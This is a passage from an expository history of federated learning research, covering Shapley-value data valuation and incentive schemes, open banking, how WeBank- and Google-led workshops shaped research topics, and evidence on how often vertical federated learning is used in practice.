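A simpler method is to remove one party and see how much accuracy falls. It fails in this example because A and B have the same data, so removing either one does not lower accuracy. Both would receive zero, although the model would be worthless if both were removed.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies three conditions. First, the shares add up to the whole gain. Second, parties that contribute equally receive equal shares, and those that never add anything receive nothing. Third, if the data have two uses, a party's total share is the sum of its shares from each. These properties have made the Shapley value the standard measure for valuing data in federated learning, according to *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (2025).

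### Valuing data round by round

The formula is hard to use because it needs the value of every possible group. Three parties form eight groups, counting the empty one, while 20 form more than a million and 100 form about $10^{30}$. Each group would have to train its own model. The formula also doesn't account for the order in which a model learns from its data, which can matter in federated learning because the server picks different parties in each round.

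Wang and colleagues calculated a separate Shapley value for each party in each round. The server starts with the model from the previous round and tests the effect of adding the updates from different groups of that round's participants. It uses the results to divide the round's improvement among the participants, and a party's total is the sum of its shares over all rounds. The server already has the updates, so the parties don't have to train or send anything extra.

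The number of groups still doubles with each participant in a round. Ten participants require 1,024 tests, which is manageable, but twenty require more than a million. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed sampling random orders of arrival instead of trying them all. If model performance runs from 0 to 1, and every estimate must be within 0.1 of the true value with 95% probability, their formula gives about 27,000 tests for twenty participants. Ten would need about 12,000, more than the exact calculation, so sampling with this guarantee saves tests only when there are more participants.

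They tested the Shapley method on 100 simulated participants, 20 of whom had some wrong labels. The server ranked participants by value and inspected the lowest-ranked. The method found the bad participants about as well as removing one party at a time when everyone's data followed the same pattern, and did better when the data was non-IID. It was also better at finding participants who were secretly training the model to misclassify chosen images.

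The values were less reliable as a basis for payment. A model improves quickly at first and slowly later, so the server overpays participants it happens to choose early. Suppose the first round raises accuracy by 20 points and the last by 1, with ten equally useful participants in each. A participant chosen only for the first round is credited with 2 points, while one with identical data chosen only for the last is credited with 0.1. Wang and colleagues found that rescaling each round made bad participants easier to spot, but the shares then no longer added up to the total gain. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) also identified unfairness as a weakness of the round-by-round method.

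*FedCoin* (2020), which became another chapter, proposed a blockchain on which outside computers compete to calculate Shapley values instead of solving Bitcoin's otherwise useless puzzles. The blockchain records the payments, so the parties don't have to trust a central server to pay them. The design resembles the "data alliances" that Yang and his colleagues had imagined in 2019. Later designs, such as those in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025), have used sampling or moved the calculation off the blockchain to reduce the resources it requires.

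### How could a party cheat?

Participants can still gain by cheating when the formula is fair. Suppose A and B hold identical data worth 6 points and nobody else takes part. Each receives 3. If A opens a second account with a copy of its data, there are three equal participants who receive 2 each, and A collects 4. The formula treats the three accounts equally, as it should, but two of them belong to the same company. A second account doesn't always help. In the earlier example, if B were only A's second account, A would receive 8 points in total, but it would have earned 9 with a single account.

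A party can also try to make its data look more valuable than it is. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses this problem. The Shapley value rewards data according to how much better a model performs when trained with it than without it. A party that helps train both models can gain by training the second one badly.

In his keynote at the IJCAI 2020 workshop, Boi Faltings, a computer scientist at EPFL in Switzerland, argued that people who volunteer data may have ulterior motives that bias what they provide. Payments could outweigh those motives, but only if they reward truthful and accurate data. He thought payments based on a party's influence on the model suited federated learning.

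Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of what a company should be paid, because it doesn't reflect what the company spent on collecting its data or how long it must wait for the model to earn money. Earlier in 2020, Han Yu, Yang and others had proposed a scheme that took both into account. Wang and colleagues suggested combining that scheme with their own method, which would measure each party's contribution.

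### Open banking

The chapter on open banking applies federated learning to an existing market, in which customers can give other companies access to their bank data. *Federated Learning for Open Banking* (Long, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports that Britain's competition authority ordered nine large banks in 2016 to open their data to licensed start-ups. By August 2020, 240 regulated providers had enrolled. Australian customers gained a similar right in July 2020.

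Long and colleagues expected customers to prefer training a model on their own devices to selling their data. A coordinator would combine the results, much as Google's server does with phones. But customers behave very differently, and one shared model may suit none of them. Long and colleagues therefore recommended grouping similar customers and training a separate model for each group. One method looks for the set of group models $W^{(k)}$ that minimises

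$$\sum_i p_i \min_k \lVert W_i - W^{(k)} \rVert^2$$

where $W_i$ is customer $i$'s own model and $p_i$ is the weight given to that customer. Suppose four customers with equal weights have values of 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 and 5.4 for some parameter. A single average would be 3.15, far from all of them. Two groups would have averages of 1.1 and 5.2.

Fraud detection presents another problem because most customers have never been victims of fraud. Their devices hold only examples of legitimate payments, so a model trained on one device has no examples of fraud to learn from. A data market might also charge for each access to a customer's profile, in which case the coordinator would have to finish training in very few rounds.

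Long and colleagues said less about paying customers for their data. They named two open problems, how to persuade people to take part and how to measure what each person contributes, and referred readers to other work on both.

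## Did the workshops and the book change what researchers worked on?

Vertical federated learning and incentive mechanisms were small topics in 2019, and researchers outside Yang's circle now work on both. That alone doesn't show that his workshops and book led them to do so. The case for influence would be convincing if a topic was rare before these events, the organisers promoted it there, and outsiders later took it up. Vertical learning nearly meets this test, but incentives meet it less well because researchers in mobile networking were already working on them by 2018.

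### What the Vancouver papers were about

The NeurIPS workshop of December 2019 gives a good early picture of the field, since Google and WeBank both had staff among the organisers and authors submitted anonymously. Sorted by title, the 33 accepted papers on NeurIPS's list fall into eight groups:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Optimisation and communication | 9 |
| Non-IID data and personalised models | 8 |
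| Privacy | 6 |
| Applications | 3 |
| Attacks and abnormal clients | 2 |
| Datasets | 2 |
| Vertical federated learning | 2 |
| Incentives | 1 |

Some papers fit more than one group, but neither of the last two groups would be large under any reasonable sorting. Just over half the papers dealt with too much communication or with data that differ from one party to the next, both familiar problems from Google's work on phones.

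All three papers on vertical learning and incentives had authors from the WeBank group. Yang Liu co-wrote the vertical paper on reducing communication, and Qiang Yang co-wrote the one on logistic regression. Both co-wrote the incentive paper with Han Yu and others. It used a payment rule from auction theory, designed so that participants do best by being honest. So the organisers were promoting these topics in 2019, but outsiders were not yet bringing work on them to the workshop.

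The topics were just as rare elsewhere. *FedML* (2020), the software library paper that Yang co-wrote, sorted a public list of 493 federated learning papers by subject in July 2020. Eight were on vertical learning and five on incentives, compared with 56 on distributed optimisation and 71 on wireless communication and cloud computing.

### Vertical learning spreads

*Vertical Federated Learning* (Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik, 2022) reviewed 136 papers on the subject and found that research up to 2018 was mainly about horizontal learning, and that the number of vertical papers rose significantly from 2019. The first workshops were held that year, but Yang's article on the three types of federated learning also came out then.

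The whole field was growing at the same time. *A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Learning* (2020) counted 13 papers in 2018, 81 in 2019 and 50 in the first three months of 2020. The number of vertical papers would have grown even if their share of the field had stayed the same. Khan and her colleagues also searched for the words "federated learning", so their count would miss studies of the same problem under older names.

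The programme of a later NeurIPS workshop, *Federated Learning: Recent Advances and New Challenges* (2022), lists 74 contributed papers, three of them with vertical learning in the title. This rough measure gives a share of 4%, compared with 6% in 2019. The fall means little with so few papers, but there is no sign of a large increase.

However, none of the three papers was by Yang, Liu, Fan or Yu, though Shiqiang Wang, who had helped to organise the Macao workshop, co-wrote one. That paper dealt with cases where the parties share only some of their customers, a problem close to Yang's transfer learning. Its method also learns from unlabelled records, and achieved up to twice the accuracy of ordinary vertical learning when labels were scarce. Stacy Patterson gave an invited talk at the same workshop on reducing the communication that vertical learning needs. She noted that advances in horizontal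 learning don't carry over directly, because the models and the training procedure are different.

Other organisers also included the subject. In 2023 the call for the *Workshop on Federated Learning Systems* at MLSys, a conference on the engineering side of machine learning, listed vertical and hybrid data among its topics, along with incentives for large federations of organisations. A call is weaker evidence than a paper, since organisers can list a topic on which nobody submits anything, but there are papers on the subject too. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (2024) reported rapid recent progress, with many problems still open.

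Vertical learning therefore passes the test reasonably well, but the 2019 article may have done more to spread it than the workshops did. Researchers still cite the article for the division into horizontal and vertical learning, and it won a Frontiers of Science Award in Beijing in July 2025, according to PolyU (2025). Yang also had an outlet in journals, as one of six editors who introduced a special issue on federated learning (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2022, *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Federated Learning*).

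### Incentives had more than one origin

*Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2022) cites a 2018 paper on pricing and relaying messages in federated learning, and a 2019 paper that applied contract theory to mobile networks. Networking researchers had their own reason to study payment, without a bank suggesting it, because training uses a phone's battery and bandwidth.

Yang's venues did add to this work. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2021) cites a classification of incentive schemes from the first workshop in 2019. In May 2026, *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* cited the 2020 book's chapter on using the Shapley value to divide rewards. But Dawn Song of Berkeley and four colleagues wrote that chapter. They were not part of the WeBank group, so the book gave an outlet to work that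 had begun elsewhere.

The best example of outsiders taking up the topic comes from three researchers at Berkeley. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, asked why a company would collect data at all if it could use a model trained on everyone else's. They assumed that company $i$ weighs a model's accuracy against the cost of collecting data:

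$$u_i(m) = a(m) - c_i m$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples the company collects, $c_i$ is the cost of each, and $a(m)$ is the accuracy of the resulting model. In their simplified version, accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off:

$$a(m) = a_{opt} - 2\sqrt{k/m}$$

where $a_{opt}$ is the best accuracy possible and $k$ measures the difficulty of the task. A company working alone does best with $k^{1/3}c_i^{-2/3}$ examples.

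Suppose $a_{opt}$ is 0.95, $k$ is 1 and each example costs as much as 0.001 of accuracy is worth. A company working alone would collect 100 examples and get a model that is 75% accurate. If ten such companies shared a model, they would stop collecting once they had 100 examples between them, because another example would cost its owner more than the extra accuracy is worth. The shared model would also be 75% accurate. If each company had collected 100 examples, it would have been about 89% accurate.

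Karimireddy and his colleagues proposed giving each company a model whose accuracy depends on how much data it contributes. They proved that this prevents free-riding without any payments. They also pointed out that rewards based on the Shapley value assume companies are already willing to contribute their data. But they make the demanding assumptions that every company wants the same model and draws on the same kind of data, and their basic analysis leaves out privacy.

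They presented this work at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop, where three of the 74 papers had incentives in the title. Two of those three were among the 12 papers chosen for talks. The second of these talks, by Yae Jee Cho and colleagues, dealt with clients that would do better with their own model than with the shared one. Yang's 2019 definition of accuracy loss had left out the client's choice between the two. The group's algorithm changes the weight of each client's update so that more clients benefit from joining, and it increased the number that did by 30–55% compared with standard methods.

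Work in this area has continued. *OPUS-VFL* (2025) combined incentives with vertical learning, and *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) cited the Berkeley study. In *SI-ChainFL* (2026), Zhao, Dai and colleagues designed a Shapley-based scheme for sharing data about high-speed trains.

WT-Shapley, a scheme for natural gas companies that also used the Shapley value, won a prize at the 2022 AAAI workshop. This is weaker evidence of influence than the earlier examples, because Yang, Yu and Fan helped to run the workshop. Aha and colleagues record that the organisers invited workshop papers to a special issue of a journal on big data. This shows that the organisers were still promoting incentives in 2022.

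### Google's competing agenda

In June 2019 Google brought about 50 academics and 50 of its own staff to Seattle for two days. Google (2019) listed four aims: to increase academic interest in the subject, to promote research using its open-source software, to identify open problems, and to form partnerships.

Two months before the first workshop at IJCAI, Yang spoke about federated transfer learning at Google's event, and Han Yu gave a short talk there on incentive mechanisms.

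The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* came directly out of this meeting. Participants split into the same five groups on both afternoons, and the second day's sessions were listed in the programme as "editorial". Four of the groups closely match chapters of the finished paper: efficiency, relaxing the core assumptions, attacks, and privacy and fairness. By McMahan's count, 22 Google researchers and 36 academics wrote the survey. Yang was among the academics, listed under his university affiliation.

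The survey's priorities were quite different from Yang's. Unless they said otherwise, Avent and colleagues were writing about phones and similar devices, of which there might be billions, with only a fraction available at any time. They treated learning between 2 and 100 organisations as a variation on this setting. Vertical learning and incentives share a section of about two pages, in a main text of nearly 90 pages. That section is in a chapter that they said was not their main focus.

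Yang's ideas are prominent in those two pages. The survey credits his group with the terms for horizontal and vertical federated learning, and mentions WeBank's software and the IEEE project that he chaired. It describes incentives as particularly relevant to organisations that may be competitors. It also raises the idea, two and a half years before the Berkeley study, of giving parties better or worse models depending on what they contribute. So by the end of 2019, Yang's topics were a small part of Google's agenda.

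Most researchers followed priorities closer to Google's and built mainly on its work. *A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Machine Learning* (2020) ranked Google first by output with 21 papers, followed by IBM with 11 and WeBank, a productive newcomer, with 8. Google also led in citations with 2,269, followed by Stanford with 217 and ETH Zurich with 130.

Later, much of the literature appeared outside the conferences where Yang organised workshops. *Evolving Topics in Federated Learning* (2024) found that annual output peaked in 2023. A journal on the internet of things published the most papers, about 380, followed by a communications conference with nearly 300.

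Privacy law encouraged the research too. The organisers of the 2019 NeurIPS workshop cited new rules in the EU, China and California as reasons for the work, and Yang gave the same three examples in *An Introduction to Federated Learning*. Companies also wanted the technique. By late 2019 Apple was using federated learning for its keyboard and for recognising "Hey Siri", and Google had extended it from its keyboard to other features on its phones.

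These pressures can explain why federated learning grew, but they explain less well why some researchers chose vertical learning, which is of little use for phones that all hold the same kind of record. Yang's group has a better claim to have influenced that choice.

### From privacy to trust to foundation models

The workshop titles changed with the field. The 2019 and 2020 titles included "user privacy" and "data confidentiality". In 2022 the organisers used "trustable" and "trustworthy" to describe federated learning, and from 2023 the main subject was foundation models.

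ICML, another large machine-learning conference, held an event in 2020 with almost the same title as the Macao workshop, and McMahan gave a keynote there. But privacy had been one of Google's reasons for federated learning since 2016, so the Macao organisers had named an existing concern.

Research on trustworthy federated learning had also begun before the theme appeared in the 2022 titles. In July 2020, *FedML* already used "trustworthiness" as a heading for work on privacy, attacks, fairness and incentives. The 2022 titles therefore described a category already in use, though Yang was a co-author of *FedML*, so this doesn't show that outsiders used it first. Other researchers could mean something narrower by the word. Bo Li's invited talk on trustworthy federated learning at NeurIPS in 2022 covered attacks, privacy and fairness, but its abstract did not mention rewards.

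The workshops were clearly following a trend when they took up foundation models. Their first NeurIPS event on the subject was in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT made large language models famous. Researchers in many other parts of AI were also turning to foundation models.

### Did WeBank have too much influence?

WeBank had a product to promote, its federated learning framework FATE. In its press release about the Macao workshop, WeBank presented the workshop as one of its achievements and advertised FATE as the world's first industrial-grade framework of its kind. The award ceremony it hosted in Vancouver and the datasets it supplied for the IJCAI 2020 workshop may also have attracted users to FATE.

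However, WeBank was never the only organisation supplying organisers, since IBM, Google, Apple and several universities did too. Konečný and McMahan of Google between them co-wrote four of the accepted papers in Vancouver, as many as Yang did. Google had also said openly that its Seattle workshop was meant to promote its software.

Having several companies organise a workshop helps prevent any one of them from controlling it, but is less protection against interests they share. Google, Apple and WeBank all stood to gain if researchers accepted that federated learning made it safe to train on private data. But there is little sign that WeBank steered the Vancouver programme towards its own business. Only three of the 33 papers were about vertical learning or incentives, and the bank won none of the awards. WeBank probably had more influence at IJCAI, where it supplied more of the organisers.

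### Do companies use vertical learning?

WeBank said in 2019 that federated learning was already helping it build joint models for credit risk and money laundering. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), which lists Yang as last author, described rapid growth in real-world applications.

A more recent assessment is much less favourable. In *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) wrote that organisations had put very few vertical systems to use. They based this on earlier studies rather than their own count. But Lixin Fan of WeBank, who co-wrote the paper, had edited the 2020 book with Yang and had no obvious reason to play down the method's success.

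Wu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the data. Most methods assume that the parties hold records on exactly the same people and can match them without error. To see how often this happens, Wu and colleagues took a collection of 100,000 databases drawn from Wikidata, the public store of facts linked to Wikipedia. They treated each database as a separate party, sampled 1,000 at a time and compared them in pairs, repeating the exercise ten times. Among pairs with some connection, they found:

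| What the two databases share | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Some columns, and every record matches | 0.2% |
| Some columns, and some records match | 3.5% |
| Some columns, but no record matches exactly | 70.9% |
| No columns | 25.4% |

When no records match exactly, a method can sometimes use approximate matches, such as slightly different map coordinates for the same building in two databases of houses. Wu and colleagues knew of no vertical method that would work when the databases share no columns. They gave the example of a bank and a bitcoin company trying to detect money laundering. The bitcoin wallets are anonymous, so nothing links them to the bank's customers.

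The 0.2% figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is for the companies Yang had in mind. A bank and a shop in the same city may both have their customers' phone numbers, so their records would probably be easier to match than two databases from Wikidata. Companies would also choose partners whose records they expected to match. But even they would rarely have exactly the same customers, and a method that needs a full match would have to discard the customers they don't share.

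Poor matching is one possible obstacle. Companies also need a reason to take part, and the May 2026 paper on rational participation shows that researchers are still looking for ways to give them one.
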